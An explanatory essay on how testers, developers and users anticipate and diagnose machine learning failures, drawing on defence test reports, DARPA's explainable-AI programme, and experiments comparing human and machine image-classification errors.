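# How human operators anticipate and diagnose machine learning failures

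## Anticipating and diagnosing failures, and what explanations were meant to do

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. A developer collects inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose mathematical function until its outputs match those answers. The finished function is called a model. Models now read X-rays, help steer vehicles and write text, and like all software they sometimes fail. The people who work with them need to anticipate and diagnose these failures. Anticipating a failure means predicting on which inputs, or in which conditions, a system will fail. Diagnosing a failure means finding its cause well enough to say when it will recur and what would fix it.

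Failures are harder to anticipate and diagnose in a learned system than in a hand-written program, because nobody chose the rules that the learned system follows. Researchers have responded with explanation methods, which are techniques for showing people why a model gave an output. Whether these methods help people anticipate or diagnose failures depends partly on what researchers designed them to do.

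### Rules that nobody wrote

Suppose a programmer wants software that spots stop signs. She might write three tests by hand: the object has eight sides, it is mostly red, and it carries the word STOP. If the program misses a sign partly hidden by a branch, she can step through the code and see that the eight-sides test failed. She can then work out from that faulty line which other signs the program will miss.

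In the learned version, she labels a few thousand photographs and uses them to train a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The training software runs a photograph through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. After enough rounds, the network labels the training photographs well. The code contains no rule about eight sides, so when the network misses a sign, she has no such rule to check and can only step through arithmetic that ran exactly as written.

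Training selects for low error on the photographs, so the system can learn any cue that lowers that error. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle that might brake whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. Such a cue is called a shortcut, meaning that it matches the right answer in the training data but not everywhere people use the system. A passenger who has watched the vehicle stop correctly at fifty stop signs will probably assume that it recognises them much as she does. That assumption is part of her mental model, her working idea of how the system behaves and when it fails, and watching the vehicle stop at another fifty would not correct it. A cognitive asymmetry exists when people and a learned system process a task in systematically different ways, so that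 people expect the wrong things of the system.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, contrast how traditional software and machine learning can be explained. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. With traditional software, they observe, the program's logic was the explanation, and a flowchart could convey it. Machine learning leaves no such logic to trace. They add that if a system's intelligence lies in its data, its bugs do too. Their example is an image system that sorted American from Russian military equipment by how brightly lit the picture was. They give no source for the story, so it illustrates what a shortcut would look like but is not good evidence that this one occurred.

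Ordinary programming errors still occur in learned systems, which lengthens the search for a cause. According to Haugh and colleagues, an investigator must first rule out faults in the sensor and the signal processing. She must then determine whether the fault lies in the system's perception of the scene, its reasoning about it or its choice of action, and finally whether the cause is a coding error, an inadequate algorithm or bad training data. Only a coding error can be traced to a specific line of code. Haugh and colleagues expect this work to be "slow at best and impossible at worst" without some way to monitor the system's internal states.

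### A linesman in Inverness

A football match in October 2020 illustrates anticipation and diagnosis as separate tasks. Inverness Caledonian Thistle, a Scottish club, streamed a home game against Ayr United from an unmanned Pixellot camera whose software was supposed to follow the ball. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, the camera kept turning to a linesman's sunlit bald head, and viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal. The league said this happened in a few brief instances, but one viewer complained of seeing the ball for only half the match.

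Anticipating this failure would have meant listing, before the season, what besides the ball is round, pale and moving near a touchline. IFLScience described the bald linesman as a challenge that nobody had foreseen, but a tester could have listed him without knowing how the software worked.

When a camera mistook a linesman's bald head for the ball and spoiled the stream of a match, viewers suggested giving him a hat or moving the camera to the other side of the pitch, away from the glare. The second remedy assumes more than the first, because it depends on glare being part of the cause. If the software responds to any round, pale object, the failure will return on a cloudy day and moving the camera will do little. If glare is necessary, the failure will stop under cloud or when the sun is behind the camera. Filming the same linesman under an overcast sky would largely settle which explanation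 is right. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020) quotes a company statement that acknowledged the problem and promised an improvement by the next game, but the statement as quoted gave no cause.

When a case ends this way, researchers have no correct answer to score a diagnosis against. Some therefore use planted faults, which are defects they put into a model so that they know the correct answer from the start.

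How much anticipation and diagnosis people do depends on their role. A tester plans and carries out trials of a system and reports where others can rely on it, so most of her work is anticipation, including of conditions the system has not yet encountered. A developer builds or trains the system and can change it, so his diagnosis has to lead to a repair, which might mean adding training footage of bald officials. An operator runs or supervises the system in use and has to anticipate failures early enough to intervene. An end user acts on the system's output in his own work. The match commentator at Inverness was an end user, because he commentated over the camera's pictures and had to tell viewers what was going wrong and apologise. Operators are also end users, but testers and developers are not. The Department of Defense divides the problems caused by opaque components along similar lines: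 testers mischaracterise performance, developers build in inadequate safeguards, and operators rely on the system too much or too little.

### What a person sees

Explanation methods put very different things in front of these people.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME repeatedly hides patches of a photograph or drops words from a text, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The user sees the few patches or words with the largest weights. SHAP divides credit among features using a rule from game theory. For each feature, it averages the change in output when that feature is added, over the different orders in which the features could be added. The scores sum to the difference between this output and the average one. If a lending model gives an applicant 0.70 and the average is 0.50, a SHAP chart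 might show +0.30 for income and −0.10 for existing debt. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would affect the output, using the same kind of derivative as training but with respect to pixels instead of weights. On the Inverness footage, any of these methods might well have highlighted the linesman's head, but a viewer still would not have known whether shape, colour or glare had caused the error.

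Explanation by similar examples retrieves the training cases that the model treats as most like the current one. A person might see photographs of footballs in bright sunlight and have to work out what they have in common with the linesman.

A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The rejected applicant learns that she would have got the loan if she had owed less. For the camera, the counterfactual might be the same picture with a cap on the linesman, which would have led the software to follow the ball.

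Language models, which learn to continue text, can also write out reasoning in ordinary prose to accompany an answer. However, the model generates that reasoning too, and it may leave out whatever influenced the answer most.

Other researchers study internal activations, the numbers each layer of a network produces as it processes an input. They look for patterns in these numbers that correlate with something a person can name. They may then show people a gallery of the images that most strongly activate one part of the network, with a label such as "round and white", or a record of how the output changed when they switched that part off.

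### Four purposes

Haugh and colleagues, considering military systems, named four purposes for explanations: diagnosis, prediction, bounding and trust. Diagnosis means finding out why a system misbehaves, which is a step towards fixing it. Prediction means forecasting what the system will do in given circumstances. Experimenters study this as simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output with or without an explanation. Bounding means finding the limits of dependable performance, so that commanders can write procedures for using the system and engineers know where only live monitoring will prevent bad behaviour. Trust matters where people and machines work as a team, because the team's performance may depend on how well the people feel they understand why the machine acts as it does.

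Prediction and bounding make up most of what a tester means by anticipation. Trust, at least in that wording, fits poorly with them because a person can feel that she understands a system and be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, Haugh and colleagues ask for the more demanding "calibrated" trust, which should rise and fall with the system's performance.

They warn that each purpose will generally need its own kind of explanation. One that helps a developer with diagnosis may be much too unwieldy for an operator or a commander. They report no experiment to support this judgement, but the methods give reasons to believe it. A heat map covers one frame of one match, which is enough to begin a diagnosis. Bounding has to cover every ground, every kind of light and every official, so a tester needs a decision model, meaning a tested account of which information drives the system's decisions. A collection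 of heat maps can at best help a tester build one.

The same paper distinguishes measuring a system from explaining it. Haugh and colleagues define cognitive instrumentation as any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that give a system its autonomy, much as engineers measure temperature, voltage or torque inside hardware under test. A complete set of measurements would be too complex for anyone to understand, and too small a set would not support an explanation, so someone has to find the smallest sufficient set and build an explanation from it in human terms. Haugh and colleagues see "many tricky steps" between a printout of the weights in layer 17 and the remark that the system seems to recognise cats by their ears and colouring. Progress on measurement has been slow. Seven years after the paper, the Department of Defense still described cognitive instrumentation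 as an emerging solution for which resources were lacking, and cautioned that it might not make AI components understandable.

Haugh and colleagues go further, arguing that any valid explanation must rest on accurate measurements of internal states, a standard LIME fails because it uses only inputs and outputs. This requirement is persuasive for diagnosis, since a developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what went wrong inside it. It is less persuasive for prediction, because someone who has learned by trial and error that the camera turns to anything round and pale can forecast the next failure without measuring any internal state. The requirement is more convincing when applied to systems that report their own reasons. Haugh and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check such reports against what happened inside the system, and the same holds for the reasoning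 that language models now write.

### The end user in DARPA's programme

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The programme began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. DARPA's founding announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of enabling end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and defined the end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. When prospective bidders asked how expert this person would be, DARPA answered in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would be an expert in the subject at hand but not in machine learning. David Gunning, who managed the programme, confirmed in TechTalks'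 *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that DARPA had chosen a lay user early on.

In his slides for the launch event, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user asks an AI system, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" These two questions are close to anticipation and diagnosis, but they did not get equal weight. The plan for measuring explanations covered the user's satisfaction, mental model, task performance and trust, and the mental model included predicting what the system would do and assessing its strengths and weaknesses. Identifying and correcting errors came last, as "extra credit". DARPA explained to bidders that correcting mistakes would be beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

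The announcement blurs the line between testers and end users. One of its two examples of an end user is an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a recommendation. The other is a "test operator" who does a tester's job, trying out a new autonomous system to decide how to use it on future missions. Three years later, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha kept the analyst but replaced the test operator with an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route.

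Haugh and colleagues, writing in the programme's second year, thought it represented all four of their purposes. That is a fair description of the programme's design, although diagnosis was only an optional part and the intended user could not retrain a model. An analyst with one recommendation in front of her needs an explanation that is quick to read and true of that recommendation. A tester choosing next month's trials needs to know about cases that have not happened yet, and a developer needs a cause that he can remove. DARPA's teams and many other researchers went on to give people explanations and measure what they could do with them. The remaining question is which of the four purposes the evidence shows the methods have served, and for whom.

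## Why human expectations carry over badly to learned systems: the theoretical case

Testers can't try a system in every condition it will meet, so they have to draw conclusions about conditions they haven't tried. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, examines what justifies those conclusions. It argues that a tester needs a decision model of the system. Without one, she will probably fall back on what she knows about people, and a learned system may not work as people do.

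### From tested conditions to untested ones

In ordinary testing, a test pilot flies a new aircraft at a few combinations of speed, altitude and load, many of them close to its expected limits. If it flies well there, she infers that it will also fly well at the gentler settings in between. Aerodynamics justifies the inference, because she knows that speed, altitude and load cause the changes she observes, and that the same physics governed the last aircraft she tested.

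When a system makes decisions, the important causes of its behavior are pieces of information. Porter and colleagues compare a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots any enemy who comes too close. The two do much the same job, but nobody needs an elaborate trial to learn what sets off a pressure mine, because it responds to weight, whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it. The robot uses some other criterion, and until testers know what it is, they can't predict what the robot will do when a farmer walks past with a rake on his shoulder.

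Examiners can license drivers and surgeons after a limited number of tests because they already have a fairly good model of how people decide. Porter and colleagues think that common sense is this model, a set of assumptions about how other people take in information and act on it. A driving examiner who has watched a learner keep off the kerb does not also test her beside a cliff, because he assumes she knows what a road is. Aerodynamics carries over from one aircraft to the next, but the "physics of decision making" may be quite different in a learned system from what it is in people, and may differ again in the next learned system.

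Porter and colleagues go too far when they claim that valid generalisation is impossible without such an understanding. A tester who samples at random from the conditions in which the system will work can put an upper limit on its failure rate without knowing anything about the cues it uses, provided that future conditions resemble her sample. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that this method is of limited use for autonomous systems, because nobody is likely to know the distribution from which to sample, even before an enemy starts changing it. A tester therefore needs a model of the system's decisions most when conditions change, which is also when other people most need her forecast.

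### The car and the cliff

Porter and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical self-driving car. In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, often as a kerb or a bank. A car trained and tested in such places may learn to rely on the rise, and it will seem to detect the edge well. That car would drive off a cliff, because the ground doesn't rise at the edge.

Testing could miss the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the ground rises at the edge at 98% of sites, and that the car uses only this cue. It will score 98%. A tester who sees the score might assume that the car recognises edges much as a driver does and misses one in fifty at random. On a mountain road with ten sheer drops, she would then give the car an 82% chance of passing them all (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), when in fact it would drive off the first because the ground there does not rise.

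Random testing might never show her the exception. The chance that n randomly chosen sites all have a rise is 0.98ⁿ. With 50 sites the chance is 36%, and it drops below 5% only at 149 sites. If she tests only in a town where every street has a kerb, no number of sites will be enough. A tester who suspects the cue needs to choose only one site where the road's edge does not rise, and it can be a level verge instead of the cliff.

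A car that recognises edges and a car that follows rises will both succeed at a kerb, so testing at another kerb cannot tell them apart, but they should behave differently at a level verge. Porter and colleagues recommend choosing tests this way because a test can refute a decision model but never prove one. A single failure at the verge would count heavily against the idea that the car recognises edges. It would not establish that height is the cue, since the car might be following the pale concrete of the kerb, or a sensor might have failed. The tester would need more sites to distinguish these explanations, such as a flat strip of concrete and a grassy bank. Reducing 149 sites to one also depends on her having already thought of the cue, which is the hard part of anticipation.

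Porter and colleagues suggest looking for points where predictions about a learned system turn from right to wrong. Engineers who worry about these systems often talk instead about discontinuities, points where performance suddenly turns from good to bad. In Porter and colleagues' example, the car processed the cliff as it had processed every kerb, and only the tester's prediction failed. On their view, an unexpected success deserves as much attention as an unexpected failure, because both show that the decision model is wrong.

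This is also why they think unpredictable behaviour may cause more trouble in the long run than behaviour that is bad but predictable. If an owner knows that his car fails wherever the edge of the road does not rise, he can keep it out of the mountains. If it fails less often but in places that nobody can describe, he must either accept the risk everywhere or stop driving it. The preference makes sense only when the owner can avoid the known weakness, which is hard if, for example, the car fails in the rain and he lives in a wet country.

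### Where a decision model comes from

If developers wrote a system's rules by hand, a tester can learn much of its decision model by reading the design. With a neural network, she has to vary the inputs and map how the outputs respond. Porter and colleagues count saliency maps and other explanation methods from DARPA's programme as ways of doing this, and think they can supply the beginnings of a decision model.

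Porter and colleagues also describe several obstacles. Explanation methods need large numbers of realistic inputs, which developers already want for training. Recorded footage works for a system that only labels what it receives, but not for one that chooses what to look at. A drone that cannot identify an object might fly round it for a better view, which a recording cannot supply. A simulator could, but someone would first have to check that it reproduces everything that affects the drone's decisions, and the tester needs the simulator to find out what those things are. Porter and colleagues therefore see explanation methods as a possible but resource-intensive aid to test planning. They based that judgement on the methods of 2020 and did not test it experimentally.

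A decision model can be useful before anyone has confirmed it in detail. Suppose a tester finds that a car locates the edge of the road from the painted lines. She can infer that it will fail on a dirt track. If buyers need to drive it on dirt tracks, she can send it back for redesign without further trials.

### Four kinds of asymmetry

The car in the cliff example differs from a driver in the cues it uses. People and learned systems can also differ in how sensitive they are to small changes, in which cases are difficult for them, and in how well ability at one task predicts ability at another. Each of these cognitive asymmetries undermines a different human expectation.

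People and learned systems can rely on different cues, so a person cannot tell from a correct answer how the system reached it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes pictures with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. People see an oddly coloured cat, but many image-recognition networks label the picture "elephant". An ordinary photograph of a cat does not reveal this difference, because its shape and texture both indicate a cat. Sparrow and colleagues argue more generally that the information most useful to a person on a mission is usually not the information most important to an autonomous system on the same mission.

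A small change to an input can change a learned system's output, so people can't rely on similar inputs getting similar outputs. Firestone describes a network that labelled a photograph of an orange as a power drill after researchers altered the image slightly. Someone who had seen the network label the original correctly would have had no reason to expect an error on the altered version.

People also infer one ability from another. An employer who learns that an applicant can solve university mathematics problems does not check whether she can add seven ones together. Firestone mentions machines that could solve such problems but failed at sums of that kind. Those systems are long out of date, but the inference is still unsafe. People can also fail to anticipate an ability that a system does have. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled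 Systems Guidebook* (2025), the ability of OpenAI's ChatGPT to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. Testers of such a model may have to find out which unplanned tasks it does reliably, as well as how well it does the planned one.

The remaining asymmetry is in whether theory can rank problems by difficulty. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects objects by their motion. Engineers can predict from the physics that fast-moving vehicles will be easy to find and stationary ones hard. For many autonomous systems, no theory provides such a ranking, so a tester is likely to rely on what seems hard to her.

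### Which pictures are hard

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, measured how far the same pictures are difficult for both people and machines. They used 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in which every picture shows one of ten things, such as a frog, a ship or a truck. Three sets of human labels were right for 81.9% to 82.8% of the pictures. The researchers trained thirteen image classifiers on human labels for another 40,000 pictures, and the classifiers got 84.5% to 90.0% right.

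In Liu and colleagues' results, a basic classifier was wrong on 15.0% of the pictures and a human annotator on 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 2.7% of the pictures (0.150 × 0.181). The actual figure was 4.2%, about one and a half times as high. The machine partner that shared the fewest errors with the same classifier was wrong on 10.1% of the pictures, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 1.5%. The actual figure was 7.7%, about five times as high.

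The researchers' own measure of similarity gave the same impression. Using a set of pictures balanced between right and wrong answers, they averaged how often one classifier was right when the other was right and how often it was wrong when the other was wrong. A pair whose performances were unrelated would score 0.50. Pairs of a person and a machine scored 0.46 to 0.49, while pairs of machines scored 0.59 to 1.00. The machines in these pairs had not all learned from the same annotator's labels. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they varied the network design.

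Liu and colleagues also ranked the pictures by how difficult they were for the classifiers. As the classifiers' confidence rose from zero to one, the fitted line for human accuracy rose only from 70% to 81%, a slope of 0.11. When they ranked pictures by how many classifiers got them right, the human slope was 0.08. The machine slope was 1.00 in both cases, but this exaggerates the contrast. In the second ranking, a slope near one was close to inevitable, because the share of classifiers that get a picture right is almost the same thing as their average accuracy. The low human slopes are more informative, because they show that a picture's difficulty for machines is a poor guide to its difficulty for people. Where the classifiers had low confidence, people were more accurate than the machines.

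In the reverse comparison, however, people and machines both did worse on pictures that people took a long time to label or disagreed about. A tester who picks pictures that look hard to her will therefore find some of a classifier's failures but miss those on pictures that look easy.

One of the statistical tests complicates the claim that machines make different mistakes from people. Liu and colleagues compared how often two parties gave the same wrong label. A person and a machine did so about as often as two people did, and the test found no significant difference (p = 0.97). The machines stood out for how much they agreed with each other. This fits with Sparrow and colleagues, who expect autonomous machines with the same design and training to fail in the same ways, perhaps across a whole force at once. If one copy of the software misses an intruder, a second copy probably will too,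 whereas a second human guard may notice him.

These results come from one dataset of small images and a limited set of classifiers, and Liu and colleagues caution that they might not hold elsewhere. Still, the results give testers a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

### Between two test points

Sensitivity to small changes also complicates test planning. The Department of Defense uses the term "brittleness" when a very small change in input leads to a sharply different output. A tester who cannot recreate an input exactly may therefore be unable to repeat a result. A good average can also conceal rare but severe failures, so the department's guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps with different methods.

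Testers often choose their conditions by design of experiments, a set of statistical methods for learning as much as possible from a limited number of trials. They then interpolate to estimate performance between the tested conditions, assuming that performance changes continuously. They use the variation at the tested points to judge how wrong their estimates might be.

Suppose a system recognises a stop sign with a confidence of 0.90 at 100 metres and again at 200 metres. If confidence can change by at most 0.001 per metre, then at 150 metres it must lie between 0.85 and 0.95. In general, if two equal readings are taken a distance h apart and the maximum rate of change is L, a reading between them can differ from them by at most L × h/2. Engineers can often get a reasonable value for L from physics. In a neural network, however, a change in the input too small for a person to notice can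 reverse the output, so L may be far too large for the limit to be useful. A tester who estimates L from a few steady readings will think the system is more predictable than it is. For this reason, the Department of Defense warns that design of experiments tends to overestimate predictability and miss the worst cases.

Physical systems change abruptly too, but engineers usually know where to expect it. Aircraft behave differently near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and a two-way voice link becomes much harder to use as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can add trials around those values. For most machine learning systems, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. Unacceptable performance may occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions instead of beginning at its edges.

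The guidebook recommends searching for failures directly. In adversarial testing, software uses the result of each trial to choose the next, which steers the search toward inputs that cause failures. Current tools for automating this need a simulator that the testers have already approved, so the difficulty that Porter and colleagues raised applies here too. Mathematical analysis of a trained network can sometimes establish an upper limit on its error.

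Brittleness raises some doubt about the case for decision models. Porter and colleagues assume that testers can find an account of the system that is simple enough to use and accurate enough to rely on. If failures follow no describable pattern, there may be no such account, and testers can only search for failures and report them. However, failures can look patternless simply because people have described them in the wrong terms. The places where the car would leave the road might look randomly scattered on a map, but they would form a single group if sorted by the height of the road's edge.

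### Why systems should keep their own records

Situations that look the same to a person can also give a system different inputs, which makes failures harder to diagnose. Suppose a tester drives a car towards a stop sign ten times and each time writes down "clear day, dry road, 40 km/h". The car stops eight times and drives through twice, so its behaviour looks random from her notes. But the sun moved between runs, the camera adjusted its exposure and the sign appeared in slightly different parts of the frame, so the network received ten different sets of numbers. It might give the same output every time it receives the same numbers.

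Porter and colleagues argue that a human description merges many variables that the system processes separately, so behaviour determined by the exact inputs looks random to someone working from the description. An investigator who recreates the situation as described may get a different result and learn little from it. More careful notes would not solve the problem, because people cannot write down every sensor reading and cannot observe the system's internal states at all.

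Porter and colleagues therefore want systems to record at least their exact inputs and resulting behaviour, and ideally the steps in between. With the inputs from one of the two failed runs, a developer could replay the moment in software, change the brightness or the position of the sign, and see which change made the car stop. A record of the intermediate steps would let an investigator find where an error first occurred.

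Sparrow and colleagues explain why those intermediate steps matter by dividing an autonomous system's work into perceiving the scene, reasoning about it and selecting an action. A car that drives through a stop sign may have failed to detect the sign, detected it but assigned it to a side road, or interpreted everything correctly but given too much priority to keeping up with traffic. A bystander would see the same behaviour in all three cases, but each fault needs a different repair.

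A system can also go wrong when everything in its records is true but the records lack something the decision requires. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a car that brakes badly on ice because it has no information about temperature or recent weather. Improving the braking software might achieve little if the car needs another sensor.

Porter and colleagues want investigators to examine surprising successes as well as failures, since a bad method may produce a good result by luck. A failure may be a rare error from a sound method or the predictable result of a poor one. A developer who does not know which may just add training data. That might fail to fix the fault, and it might disrupt behaviour that used to be reliable.

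Porter and colleagues propose a "built-in infrastructure for recording data" that would securely collect, transmit and store everything a diagnosis might need throughout a system's life. Security matters because an enemy who could read the records might work out how the system decides, and one who could alter them might corrupt its future training. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. The programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to allow recording equipment inside the systems, so a system can be opaque to its testers even when its developers understand it.

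The proposal works best when developers have built a system from separate parts whose outputs people can interpret. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that in a single large network, it is unclear what to record between the input and the final output. Haugh and colleagues' cognitive instrumentation has the same problem. An investigator could still save the inputs and replay the failure, but would need another method to locate the cause inside the network.

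### When people and machines take different tests

Firestone collected examples of strange machine errors to question what they prove. Psychologists distinguish what a creature knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer when researchers show them an object floating without support, which suggests that it surprises them. They may drop toys because they control their hands poorly. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need similar care, because the two often face different constraints.

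Some constraints apply only to people. Human eyes blur fine detail on a screen, while a network receives the exact value of every pixel. In an experiment that Firestone describes, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for image alterations that still fooled them. To make the networks label a cat as a dog, the alterations had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who glimpsed the altered picture also called it a dog.

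Other constraints apply only to machines. Networks have confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle, which is less bizarre given that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice, participants picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Test material can bias a comparison between people and networks if it is selected using results from only one of them. Ullman and colleagues used human results to select small patches of pictures. People's accuracy at recognising the objects collapsed when the patches shrank past a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. When Funke and colleagues selected patches using the networks' results, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

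A difference between people and networks that comes from training can look more permanent than it is. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the object, and those networks then labelled the cat with elephant skin as a cat.

One difference that survived this scrutiny is in judging whether two shapes are the same. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance on sameness. On one version of the sameness task, people needed six examples, while the best network did not do significantly better than chance after a million. Blurred vision cannot explain the gap, since people did better, and neither can restricted labels, since people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone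 concludes that the difference is probably deep, at least for networks of that design. The experiment dates from 2018, so it is weak evidence about newer designs.

Firestone wants to know whether machines resemble human minds, but a tester wants to know what a system will do in use. There, a camera's input doesn't pass through a human retina, and a classifier may be unable to answer "none of these". Errors that come from such constraints can still cause accidents. Firestone treats the need for different patches as a fairly minor difference, because it shows only that people and networks rely on different features. That difference is serious for a tester because it can send the car over the cliff.

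His argument is more useful for diagnosis, because different causes call for different repairs. If a classifier labels a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle because it has to choose a label, a developer could let it decline to answer. If it relies on texture because texture was enough to classify its training pictures, the developer could change the pictures. Retraining on the new pictures would also change the decision model, so a tester would have to recheck her account of the system.

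The crossword experiment also suggests how people could better anticipate failures. A person who asks what the pattern is would not expect the answer "crossword puzzle". If she asks which label on the list fits it best, she has a better chance of predicting the answer, even without learning anything about the network's internal workings.

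## Experiments on predicting where a model will fail

Experimenters have tested how well people predict a model's behaviour without an explanation of the model. Some participants guessed which label a network had given to a strange picture, and others judged which questions a language model could answer. Most were members of the public doing paid tasks online, so the results apply more directly to end users than to professional testers. People usually beat chance in these experiments, but that alone does not show that they can anticipate failures, because the results depend on what the experimenters asked and how they scored the answers.

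### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong. Someone who predicts success every time is right about 900 inputs, so her accuracy is 90%, but she anticipates none of the failures. A colleague flags 150 inputs as likely failures, including 60 of the 100 that the model gets wrong. He also correctly predicts success on 810 inputs, so his accuracy is 87%, lower than hers even though he anticipated more failures.

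Two other figures describe his performance better: he caught 60% of the failures (60 of 100), and 40% of his warnings were correct (60 of 150). If he had flagged 150 inputs at random, he would have caught about 15 failures. An operator who checks every input he flagged makes 150 checks to stop 60 failures, which is worthwhile if a failure costs more than 2.5 times as much as a check.

Accuracy becomes even less informative as models improve. If the model fails on only 10 inputs in 1,000, predicting success every time is 99% accurate. Suppose the colleague still catches 60% of failures and still wrongly flags 10% of successes. Only 6 of his 105 warnings will be correct, and the operator may soon stop reading them.

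Many experimenters ask people to choose between two options, one of which is right, so guessing scores 50% on average and anything reliably higher shows some ability. But this score does not measure how many failures the same person would catch at work, where failures are rarer and nobody narrows down the options.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with adversarial images, which are pictures made to mislead a network. They told participants about a machine that labels pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed participants pictures that had caused such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

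In the first experiment, participants saw 48 patterns that AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other 47, and they picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In a later, harder version, they chose between AlexNet's top two labels, such as bagel and pretzel for a round golden blob. Another version showed all 48 labels at once.

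The remaining experiments used other kinds of picture: handwritten digits with a few altered pixels, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, images that looked like coloured television static, and computer-drawn objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. They concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this was a poor measure of how often people and networks agreed. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the participants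 with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network by this method. They reanalyzed the original data to find the average share of pictures for which participants chose the network's label.

| What participants did | Chance | Average agreement with the network | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
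| Chose between the network's label for a pattern and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Chose between the network's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Guessed the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Labelled the pattern themselves from the same 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Matched a label to one of eight static-like images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Guessed which wrong digit the network had seen | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
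| Chose between two labels for a photograph with an altered corner | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Chose between two labels for an altered 3D object | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

Both measures are correct, but the average is more useful for anticipating failures. When participants chose from 48 labels, they did about five times as well as chance but were still wrong on nine patterns in ten. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on at least half of the patterns.

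Dujmović and colleagues also examined why people's choices agreed with the network's, which had picked its labels from 1,000 with more than 99% confidence. A few patterns looked like the object, such as one that resembled a chain-link fence. Others had a colour or a curve that fitted several labels and ruled out the rest. For 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. This suggested that people were eliminating unlikely labels, so the researchers tried to prevent that by choosing alternatives that competed with the network's label. For example, the network labelled a pattern with a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", which is a good guess next to three random labels but much less obvious next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten patterns, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, when chance was 25%.

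The researchers chose those competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is probably too low as a general estimate. Random labels give an estimate that is too high. A tester at work usually has no list of labels and has to think of "volcano" herself. Zhou and Firestone answer this kind of objection by arguing that real situations sometimes limit the possibilities. In their example, a vehicle that sees a tampered speed-limit sign can only misread it as another number. Their experiment with altered digits comes closest to that case, and average agreement in it was 16%, against 11% for guessing.

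For some images, people could not predict a network's label even when they had only a few options. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images and asked people which of three contained a given object. People agreed with the network at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single image. The researchers also collected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, but a person choosing among competing labels agreed with a network only about 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues' classifiers showed the same pattern.

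In the original experiments, participants who tried to think like the machine agreed with it on 10.1% of the patterns, while those who simply answered "What is this?" agreed on 10.0%. This suggests that people guessed by looking at the picture, and that trying to think like the machine added nothing. If so, the method works only where a network and a person respond to the same features.

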